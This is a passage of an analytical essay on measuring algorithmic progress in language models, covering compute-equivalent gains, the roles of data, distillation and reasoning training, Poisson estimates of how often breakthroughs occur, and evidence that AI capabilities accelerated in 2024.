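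The total is also very sensitive to the slopes. The statistical error in each exponent is at most 0.001, but this covers only how well a line fits the team's runs. The researchers therefore tested what would happen if the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they changed only the exponent. The second test is less realistic because it also changes the losses that they measured directly. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the logarithmic gain in both tests, so we can be more confident in the ranking than in the total.

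A bigger worry is that the comparison may have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate with equal care for both designs and confirmed that adding a second LSTM layer made results worse. But they concede that a much wider search for settings might improve the LSTM's scaling slope. The LSTM had seemed inferior to other designs once before, until Melis and colleagues tuned it properly.

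The training passages were only 128 tokens long, which may have favoured the LSTM because LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens. Earlier results on whether architecture affects the slope are mixed. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs in models of speech, but Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference in slope between the designs they compared.

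The reconstruction still falls short of the 22,000-fold gain it was meant to explain by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenization, errors in the slopes or many small innovations could explain the gap. Part of it may also come from their baseline, an LSTM design available in 2012 that they trained with AdamW, which dates from 2017, and other later practices. Their total would then omit any progress in training LSTMs before the Transformer. If the gap is real and consists entirely of other innovations, the share of the gain due to the two main changes falls from 88 to about 72 per cent on a logarithmic scale.

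There may be no gap, since 22,000 lies within the range of 485 to 35,860. But both totals have such wide ranges that they could easily have agreed by chance, so their rough agreement is weak support for either.

The reconstruction also stops at innovations from 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the early ones improved as much as they would have with about ten times more pretraining compute, though they need much more computing whenever someone uses them. Newer ways of scaling mixture of experts may also have a growing advantage, so the fixed factor of 2 could be too low for recent models. Epoch AI also observes that capabilities improved in the year before its post even though training compute grew little. A steeper slope yields larger gains only when compute grows,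 so something else must have driven that improvement. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely cause.

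## What do efficiency measurements credit wrongly or leave out?

Measurements of algorithmic progress usually include gains from better training data, because they count every improvement that growing compute doesn't explain. They largely miss methods that make bigger training runs possible or give models new abilities, because such methods don't necessarily reduce the compute needed for results that were already achievable.

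### How much came from better data?

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should treat data as a third component of progress, alongside compute and algorithms. His main example compares Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. The two have almost the same design, but Qwen3 performs far better, which he credits almost entirely to its data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on unselected web pages, whereas Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic (machine-written) mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to what people test models on.

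This example can't separate data quality from compute, because Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, and more training tokens mean more compute. Millidge admitted that he was relying on experience rather than detailed evidence. As a better test, he suggested training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, published by the Dwarkesh Podcast. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe (the design, optimizer and training settings) and one public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The first dataset is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The last is UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered with far more sophisticated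 methods.

They trained combinations of recipes and datasets at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, looking for the best model size each time. Loss on one fixed text would have favoured models whose training data resembled it, so they compared scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. These are the gains at 10¹⁹ FLOP:

| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain | Gain per year |
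|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | About 15 | 1.57 |

The gain in the last row is much smaller than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the first two. Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and found that fixed effects for each recipe and each dataset explained 88 per cent of the variance in scores. (This figure is unrelated to the 88 per cent in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction.) The other 12 per cent is a mix of interactions and noise, which cannot be separated because they trained each combination only once.

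Compute gains can fail to add up even when test scores do, because an extra point may take much more compute at one level of performance than at another. The figure to use for a total is therefore 15 rather than 44.

Patel and Han give several warnings about the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7. They mainly tuned the learning rate, so they think the recipe gains are less certain than their error bars suggest. The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a collection of 22 sources that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because its text is less useful for multiple-choice tests in everyday English. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a coding test.

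A more serious concern is that data's lead may shrink with scale. Carefully chosen text helps a small model because it can't absorb much, but a large model can learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering may also leave so little text for a large model that developers have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower quality. Some recipe changes, such as OLMo 2's extra normalisation, may help only in larger runs.

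Data still seems to matter in somewhat larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which Li and colleagues claimed a tenfold gain for a new dataset called DCLM. But most of the older web datasets in that comparison were within a factor of three of one another, so the gain came from one unusually good dataset rather than steady improvement.

The experiment also excludes the two largest changes in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing. Every recipe is a Transformer, and because Patel and Han chose the best model size for each budget, even the 2019 recipe benefits from the rebalancing. Their result is good evidence that public datasets improved more than public recipes after GPT-2, at least for small models, but it doesn't show whether data mattered more than the Transformer.

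The share of a measured gain that comes from data also depends on how performance is measured. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better training data does little to reduce loss on a fixed text but can raise test scores considerably. If he is right, data explains little of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate, which uses loss, and more of the faster rates others have calculated from test scores.

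Some of those higher scores reflect a change in what models are good at. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, knowledge that nobody tests. Most users would happily give that up for better performance on what is tested, but this is different from learning the same things with less compute.

### Distillation and synthetic data

Anson Ho, first author of the study behind the 22,000-fold estimate, partly agrees with Millidge in a post for Epoch AI's newsletter. He thinks that better data and innovations whose benefits grow with compute were both important, but he isn't sure that either fully explains the measured rates. He finds Millidge's case strongest for synthetic data and distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

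DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT with 40 per cent fewer parameters. Training it took only 3 per cent of the compute used to train BERT, an apparent gain of more than thirtyfold that leaves out BERT's own training. DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT, and training both took 1.03 times the compute of training BERT alone. If a developer distilled ten such models from BERT, the total would be 1.3 times BERT's compute, or 0.13 per distilled model, and the gain would be about eightfold.

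Distillation therefore greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, without necessarily improving the best models. As Anson Ho explains, if the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets a smaller run match it but does not show how to get a better model from another 10²⁵ FLOP. A study that counts only the student model's compute will still record a large efficiency gain. Distillation can't fully explain the high estimates, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very rapid progress.

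### The falling cost of matching GPT-2

Byrnes sorts advances in language models into five useful categories. His figures are rough impressions, because he wrote the post quickly and says he is not an expert on the subject.

| Kind of advance | Examples | Byrnes's view of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Transformer, optimizers, mixture of experts | Very large for the Transformer, then probably under tenfold since 2018 |
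| Longer texts | Attention methods that need less memory | Important, but he has no figure |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20-fold over a crude first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, filtering, distillation | Almost certainly improves the best models, by an unknown amount |
| Changes that efficiency doesn't capture | Training on human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | Not really a matter of efficiency |

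He checked this against nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open project for training a small language model cheaply. In a January 2026 statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Karpathy calculated that OpenAI had spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, using 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week at $8 an hour each. Nanochat beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests, after about three hours on eight H100s, for about $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

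Byrnes suggested that the 600-fold fall "might be something like" this:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing each year |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | Guess |
| Optimisation for the hardware | 2.5 | Guess |
| Better data | 8 | Guess |

The three guesses only have to multiply to 100. Factors of 5 for algorithms, 5 for optimisation and 4 for data would fit equally well, so the exercise shows only that Byrnes's account is possible. His factor of 8 for data is close to Patel and Han's 12.0, but the two aren't fully independent, because both comparisons start with pages that Reddit users had linked to, end with carefully filtered web text and use tests of knowledge and reasoning.

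At least one more direct test of data has happened since then. In March 2026 the project switched to a different dataset, and the time needed to beat GPT-2 fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a speedup of about 1.4 times over a dataset that was already good.

The 600-fold figure is a fall in cost, whereas most of the studies of algorithmic progress measure compute. Cheaper hardware and most optimisation lower the cost without reducing the number of operations. Only Byrnes's guessed factors for algorithms and data would count toward a compute-equivalent gain, and together they give 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. That is close to Patel and Han's joint rate of 1.57, and well below the rate of 2.5 obtained by wrongly counting the whole fall in cost as algorithmic progress.

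### Methods that make larger runs possible

Patel and Han think model research contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, so they warn against taking their low figure for recipes as a sign that it achieved little. In bigger models and longer runs, parameter updates can explode or shrink to nothing, chips can run out of memory, and training can become impractically slow. A method that solves one of these problems may have a compute-equivalent gain near 1 at the scale where researchers test it.

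Measured efficiency gains may understate the practical value of some changes. In the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, the normalisation method RMSNorm had a gain of only 1.09, but they note that it and some of the other changes made training noticeably more stable. They measured a gain of 1.67 for AdamW over SGD, but they also found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer that used SGD with batches of more than 128 passages. Developers need large batches to keep thousands of chips busy.

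Suppose the largest workable training run would be 10²¹ FLOP without some method and 10²⁴ FLOP with it. An efficiency study would credit the whole thousandfold increase to compute, even though developers could not have used the extra compute without the method. For innovations like this, progress doesn't divide neatly between compute and algorithms, because neither would have produced the result alone.

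Efficiency measurements similarly leave out work on hardware use. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. A commenter on Byrnes's post collected figures for well-known runs, which range from 30 per cent on a single chip in 2019 to 55 per cent on 12,000 chips in 2024, with Llama 4 at 39 per cent on 32,000 chips in 2025. The figures show no clear upward trend, but engineers had to keep solving communication problems between chips, which worsen as the number of chips grows, to keep utilisation from falling. FlashAttention alone made some training setups about three times faster.

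This work is also easy to count twice. If a company adds chips and its utilisation falls from 60 to 40 per cent, engineers who restore it to 60 achieve a 1.5-fold improvement. But an estimate of compute growth based on the operations the chips actually performed already includes that improvement. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's estimate of fourfold progress a year includes some of this double counting, though he can't confirm it.

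Methods for handling long texts are even harder to measure. Beyond a certain length, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens take up so much memory that the chips are almost idle. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, reduces memory use by sharing one set of keys and values among all the attention heads, but lowers quality somewhat. Grouped-query attention and DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention later recovered most of the lost quality while still using little memory. YaRN lets developers train a model mainly on short texts and adapt it to long ones afterward.

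Few of these benefits could appear in the main efficiency experiments, because Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of 128 tokens and Patel and Han used 2,048. A model needs to read far more than that to work through a large codebase, and one that can't will fail however efficiently it learned from short passages.

### Post-training and reasoning

A commenter on Byrnes's post disagreed with him, arguing that new abilities can count as efficiency. If post-training lets a small model match a larger one that lacks it, one can calculate how much compute it saved. Davidson and colleagues had done this in 2023 for a range of methods, using published results instead of their own experiments. They usually looked for a larger model that the improved one had beaten. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat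 GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20-fold.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times higher |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | Unchanged |
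| Rating 100 answers and submitting the best | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times higher |
| Cleaner science data, plus a majority vote among answers | Over 6 on two science tests, over 2,000 on two mathematics tests | Over 16 and over 64 times higher |

Most of the methods studied had a gain above 5, and the additional training typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as pretraining. But these gains are much narrower than those from more pretraining, which improves performance on many tasks. The gains in the last row alone range from 6 to 2,000, so an average would be meaningless. The figures also leave out running costs. A developer who answers a million questions a day may prefer training a bigger model to generating 100 answers per question.

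Reasoning models have the same problem on a larger scale. Their developers train them with reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt many problems and strengthens the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, estimated the gain for OpenAI's o1, the first widely known model of this kind, and some of its early successors. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1.

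On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, the estimated factor was about nine. Across three tests and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reasoning training and the longer thinking contributed about equally, which suggests a factor of roughly three each. With extended thinking, the model produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

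These estimates are uncertain, partly because Ho and Berg had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. They also ignored other improvements between successive GPT models, so in fitting their curve they attributed the resulting gains to compute. This makes compute look more effective than it was and probably makes the gain from reasoning look too small. Contaminated test data could also have distorted the results.

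Ho and Berg considered the gain from reasoning plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these tests. That holds if the Transformer's gain was 7.2-fold, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, but not if it was 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute, as Gundlach and colleagues now think. Reasoning helped a great deal with competition mathematics, but about a tenth of the tests that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models were barely better at creative writing or at guessing where a photo was taken.

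Later work suggests that the value of post-training depends on pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied models of ten sizes, pretrained with 11 compute budgets of up to 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and then trained further on puzzles whose solution is a sequence of moves. Among models of the same size, those with more pretraining still performed better after post-training.

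The researchers also compared two kinds of training example. Examples that gave only the correct moves improved first attempts at every model size, but in larger models they added less to the chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts. In larger models, examples that included the reasoning did more to raise that chance, especially on hard puzzles. A gain measured in a small model may therefore not hold in a large one, as can also happen with changes in network design.

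Nobody outside the companies has a reliable yearly rate of improvement from post-training. Anson Ho says developers publish too little about how much compute they use for it. The only yearly estimate he lists is threefold, from Anthropic's safety policy, where Anthropic calls the number informal and gives no reasoning for it.

### Should a catalogue admit only algorithms?

Patel and Han found that data was the largest source of progress in small models after 2019, so a catalogue limited to algorithms would omit it. Barnett's catalogue includes data, but only four of its 36 entries concern data or tokenization. These gaps matter only when someone uses a catalogue's entries to explain a measured total gain. In Patel and Han's experiment, data and recipe changes together produced a 15-fold gain, and dividing all of it among the recipe changes would credit them with about four times the gain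 they produced on their own.

The boundary between data and algorithms is also hard to draw. Filtering web pages with a trained classifier improves the data, but the classifier is itself an algorithm. The commenter who disagreed with Byrnes would count synthetic data as algorithmic, because better algorithms produce it. He cited AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go entirely from games against itself. Reinforcement learning for reasoning depends on large collections of problems with checkable answers, but those collections would have been far less useful before someone worked out how to train on them, so the improvement can't be meaningfully divided between the data and the training method.

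It would be more practical to include data methods under their own heading and to record each innovation's effect in a unit that suits it. For a dataset, the record would give a compute-equivalent gain and the tests used to measure it. For a parallel training method, it would give the largest run the method made possible, and for a long-context method, the longest text a model can use well. An entry for early reasoning training might read "about tenfold on mathematics and science questions, little or nothing on locating photographs, with 10 to 20 times as many tokens per answer".

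## How often do breakthroughs occur?

Breakthroughs in language-model training have come anywhere from once a decade to several times a year, depending on how large an innovation has to be before it counts. Barnett gives a date for each of the 36 innovations he traced from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3:

| Year | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
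| Innovations | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

Barnett's list averages 3.3 breakthroughs a year, and seven a year from 2022 to 2024. Gundlach and colleagues identified only two large scale-dependent changes between 2012 and 2023, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing. That is 0.18 a year, or one every five and a half years. Barnett's list includes both, so the 18-fold difference between the rates comes mainly from the threshold for what counts as a breakthrough.

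The individual gains in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction give some rates in between:

| Smallest gain that counts | Innovations that qualify, 2012–2023 | Total | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Transformer | 1 | 0.09 |
| 3-fold | The above and the Chinchilla rebalancing | 2 | 0.18 |
| 1.5-fold | The above, mixture of experts, AdamW and normalising before each layer's operation | 5 | 0.45 |
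| 1.05-fold | The above, rotary position embeddings, SwiGLU and RMSNorm | 8 | 0.73 |

A fourfold threshold would exclude the Chinchilla rebalancing, whose estimated gain is 3.7-fold at 2023 compute levels, and would halve the rate. Because that gain grows with compute, a university group and a large company could count different numbers of breakthroughs in the same history using the same threshold. The table omits better data and tokenization, and most of its estimates of smaller gains come from tests on a tiny model.

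### From a count to a probability

The Poisson model is the simplest way to turn a count into a probability. It assumes that events arrive independently of one another and at a constant average rate, λ. The probability of exactly k events in t years is then

P(k) = e^(−λt) (λt)^k / k!

The probability of no breakthroughs in t years is e^(−λt), so the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−λt). With two breakthroughs in 11 years, λ is 0.18 a year, and the expected number in the next five years is 0.91. The probability of at least one in that time is 1 − e^(−0.91), or about 60 per cent, and the probability of two or more is about 23 per cent.

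Two events in 11 years are very little evidence about the rate of breakthroughs. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number in that period runs from 0.24 to 7.2. Two or more events would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time if the expected number were 0.24, as would two or fewer if it were 7.2. The true rate could therefore be as low as one breakthrough every 45 years or as high as one every year and a half, which puts the probability of at least one in five years anywhere from about 10 to 96 per cent.

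Reasoning training, with its estimated tenfold gain, might count as a third event. Including it and extending the period to 2026 gives three events in 14 years and raises the five-year probability to 66 per cent, with a range of 20 to 96 per cent. Extending the period without including it gives 51 per cent.

Ending the period in 2024, the year OpenAI released o1, would give three events in 12 years and a probability of 71 per cent. That estimate is too high because the period would end just after a breakthrough. A fair count that included reasoning training would also require checking every other advance since 2023 against the same threshold, and outsiders can't do this while the leading laboratories keep their methods secret.

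### Is the rate constant?

If breakthroughs followed a Poisson process with a constant rate, the variance of the yearly counts would be about equal to their mean. Barnett's counts have a mean of 3.3 and a variance of 7.4, and a constant rate would produce a spread this large only about 1 per cent of the time. The extra variance may reflect how he made the list, which contains only methods still in use and so favours recent ones. There are only two of the larger breakthroughs, which is too few to test whether their rate is constant.

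There are good reasons to doubt that breakthroughs occur at a constant rate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, so researchers in 2023 could run experiments that were impossible in 2012. They also argue that limits on compute would make scale-dependent innovations harder to discover. If so, the rate of breakthroughs depends partly on how fast training compute grows.

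Breakthroughs aren't independent either. The Chinchilla rebalancing corrected a rule for training Transformers, and reasoning training works only on a model that pretraining has already made fairly capable. Barnett acknowledges that he ignored this kind of dependence when he estimated the compute behind each innovation. PTD-P, one of his 2021 entries, combines pipeline and tensor parallelism, which he lists separately under 2018 and 2019.

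When one advance makes others possible, breakthroughs tend to come in clusters with long gaps between them. Gundlach and colleagues describe such a pattern, in which rare changes of architecture interrupt long periods of small refinements. An advance can also use up an opportunity, since nobody can correct the ratio of model size to data a second time if the first correction was right. If breakthroughs come in clusters, their number will vary more from one five-year period to the next than the Poisson model predicts, so even a range of 10 to 96 per cent may be too narrow.

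### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures research productivity in several industries by dividing a technology's growth rate by the effective number of researchers. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by a researcher's wage.

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year. The yields of major American crops grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose between 6- and 24-fold, depending on the crop. There were exceptions, including long periods when cotton and wheat yields kept rising without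 more research.

Besiroglu did a similar study of machine learning for a 2020 master's thesis. According to Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Besiroglu measured effort by counting the different authors who published in each area, and progress by results on standard benchmarks, including 56 measures for computer vision. The number of computer-vision researchers rose about tenfold, but progress didn't speed up, so the average researcher contributed much less. The results were similar for language processing and machine learning on graphs (networks of linked items).

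Some people object that progress should be measured in absolute amounts, and an OECD book reports this disagreement about crop yields. If a fixed number of researchers raise a crop's yield by 1.5 units every year, growth falls from 1.5 per cent when the yield is 100 to 1 per cent when it is 150, even though the researchers achieve just as much. Clancy replies that standard growth models already allow for this. They assume that researchers' equipment improves along with the economy, so a constant number of researchers should be able to sustain a constant percentage growth rate. Bloom and colleagues' evidence contradicts that prediction.

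This objection doesn't explain the apparent decline in productivity among the researchers Besiroglu studied, because their number grew tenfold. A better objection is that many of them weren't trying to improve benchmark results. Clancy calculates that the share of corn research devoted to yields would have had to fall by 83 to 95 per cent to explain the apparent decline in productivity there, which he finds hard to believe. To offset a tenfold rise in researchers, the share working on benchmark results would have had to fall by 90 per cent. Such a large fall is easier to believe in computer vision, where many authors apply existing networks to medical scans or satellite images without trying to improve the networks.

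Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, use patent counts to challenge the general result. They find that patents per unit of research input have risen and that the link between firms' patenting and their productivity has stayed fairly steady. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. The article attributes slower growth to markets in which the most productive firms no longer grow enough relative to their rivals.

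Weak markets can't explain Besiroglu's result, because a new method can do well on a benchmark without customers. But the patent study shows that the number of influential ideas can keep pace with spending while measured progress per researcher falls. The study counts patents that influenced later ones, whatever their effect on performance, so its measure is closer to a count of new ideas than to a measure of compute-equivalent gains.

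One possible reason for falling productivity is that newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds signs of this growing burden of knowledge in AI research but notes that more resources could offset it.

The important question for forecasting is how effort will change. The next table starts from two breakthroughs in 11 years and shows how the probability of a breakthrough changes under different invented growth rates for effort.

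| Assumption | Expected breakthroughs in the next five years | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The rate per year stays constant | 0.91 | 60% |
| The rate is proportional to the number of researchers, which grows tenfold every decade | 4.7 | 99% |
| Growth in researchers has offset falling productivity so far, but now stops while productivity keeps falling tenfold every decade | 0.54 | 42% |
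| Breakthroughs come once per fixed number of tenfold increases in compute, and growth in compute slows from 4.1-fold to twofold a year | 0.45 | 36% |

Besiroglu's result counts against the second assumption, at least for ordinary benchmark progress. If rising effort has roughly offset falling productivity, a constant rate describes the past fairly well, but only because the field kept growing. The third assumption may be too pessimistic, since productivity would probably fall more slowly if fewer people were using up the available ideas. Besiroglu measured average progress, though, and large breakthroughs might respond differently to effort.

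### Do breakthroughs appear as jumps?

Researchers can also find breakthroughs by looking for sudden jumps in a measure of performance. This avoids having to decide which ideas were important, but the number of jumps still depends on the measure, the threshold for counting a jump and the expected trend.

AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, studied jumps in a wide range of technologies and last updated its results in 2021. It measured the size of each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record normally rises by one unit a year and suddenly rises by 30, the jump is roughly 30 years. The researchers checked 38 metrics and found ten events that caused a robust jump of more than 100 years in at least one. Another 53 events caused smaller or less robust jumps.

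Twelve of the 38 metrics, or 32 per cent, had a large and robust jump. The researchers deliberately chose trends they thought might contain one, so this isn't an estimate for technology in general. They describe their result as a "loose upper bound" on the frequency in similar trends. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the base rate for all technologies extremely low.

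The choice of metric made a big difference. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy released per unit of weight, but showed no clear improvement in energy per dollar. The assumed trend mattered too. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had 11 jumps of 10 to 100 years if one assumes linear or exponential growth, but none of more than ten years if one assumes hyperbolic growth.

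Neither of the project's main AI examples contained a jump of more than ten years. AlexNet's 2012 result was not such a jump when compared with results from the previous two years of the ImageNet contest. The ratings of the best chess programs showed no such jump between 1984 and 2018.

This doesn't mean AlexNet was unimportant, because a ten-year jump is much harder to achieve in a field that is already moving fast. At the 2.7-fold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, ten years of progress is about a 20,000-fold gain. The Transformer's estimated 352-fold gain at 2023 compute levels would be worth only about six years. This slightly understates the Transformer's jump, because the yearly rate includes the Transformer's own contribution, and progress before it was probably slower. But the full 352-fold gain wasn't available in 2017, because the gain grew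 with the size of training runs.

A breakthrough may therefore change the speed of progress without causing much of a jump. AI Impacts found several cases of this. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. The record speed of aircraft had been rising by 16 miles per hour each year, but rose by 129 miles per hour each year after a 1956 flight by the Fairey Delta 2.

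*Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) fitted a statistical model to successive records on machine-learning benchmarks and in video-game speedruns. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, reports that about one improvement in 50 is more than ten times as large as recent ones. At that rate, a benchmark with five new records a year would have such a jump about once a decade. Twenty similar benchmarks would together have about two a year, though a single new method could cause several of these jumps.

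### Hanson on lumpy progress

The economist Robin Hanson argues that AI research is no lumpier than other research, meaning that no more of its value comes from a few large advances. His *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* responds to people who expected one AI team to make a large discovery and leap far ahead of the others, and whose evidence included AlphaGo Zero's success at Go. He replies that one unusually large advance should hardly change anyone's view of how often such advances occur, just as one big earthquake is weak evidence of how often earthquakes occur. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

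Hanson proposed using citations to test whether machine learning has had unusually large advances. If it has, its citations should be more unequal than those of other fields. In most fields, the distribution looks much the same once each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, with most papers getting few citations and a small number getting a great many. Hanson predicted that machine learning's citations would not be more unequal, but he presented no separate figures for the field.

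Citations may be a poor measure of an advance's size. Hanson himself added that they might depend only on a paper's rank within its field. In that case, the most important paper in a field of tiny improvements could get the same share of citations as the most important paper in a field with one enormous breakthrough. He thought this unlikely, but suggested that data on patent values might be more relevant. A commenter gave the example of the atomic bomb, where many small improvements each added nothing to the explosive yield until, together, they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons.

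Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction measures gains directly, and the Transformer alone accounts for 72 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. That looks very lumpy, but Hanson asked whether machine learning is unusual, and answering that would require similar reconstructions for other fields. The Transformer also looks much less dominant in small training runs, so the answer may depend on the size of the run.

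### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. Of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 set a new record. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of those 17 models. It tested 5,000 possible dates for the change in slope and found that 8 April 2024 fit best. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. The 90 per cent interval for the speed-up is 1.3- to 3.1-fold.

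Reasoning models probably did not cause the change. The 90 per cent interval for its date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, and the first reasoning model in the data, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out later, on 12 September 2024.

The fitted date may be misleading, however, because the method requires the two lines to meet. If reasoning models caused both a sudden jump and faster growth, the second line would have to start rising before the jump in order to pass through the later scores. With Epoch AI's slopes, a jump of about three points in September would be enough to move the apparent change back to April. These are some of the record scores from the period:

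| Release | Model | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.6 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.3 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 135.2 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 |

The o1-preview model beat the previous record by 2.9 points, almost exactly the jump required. But the record had already risen by nearly six points between February and May, before any reasoning model appeared. That earlier rise may be partly noise, since the uncertainty interval for a single model's score (at 90 per cent or a similar level) can be about ten points wide. If the rise was real, something other than reasoning must have contributed to the acceleration.

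Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and judged each by how well it predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on three of them: the Capabilities Index, a mathematics index, and the length of task that models can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. The reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the result doesn't establish a precise growth rate.

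The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to use. Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

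Developers also made several changes within the same few months. They used more reinforcement learning, let models produce long chains of reasoning, and used more compute on each answer. Researchers can't separate the effects of these changes using the curves, so one might count a single breakthrough where another counts two or three. Epoch AI also acknowledges that its method looks for one breakpoint, while real accelerations might be more continuous.

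*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that a point on the index is not a fixed amount of capability, just as a rise in IQ from 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same improvement as a rise from 115 to 130. It suggests that the accelerations in Epoch's index and METR's task lengths could come from a shared flaw in measurement. If so, the acceleration is no reason to add a third breakthrough to the Poisson count. The separate estimate of a tenfold gain from reasoning training would remain as evidence, but it also depends on test scores.

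## How are these histories turned into forecasts?

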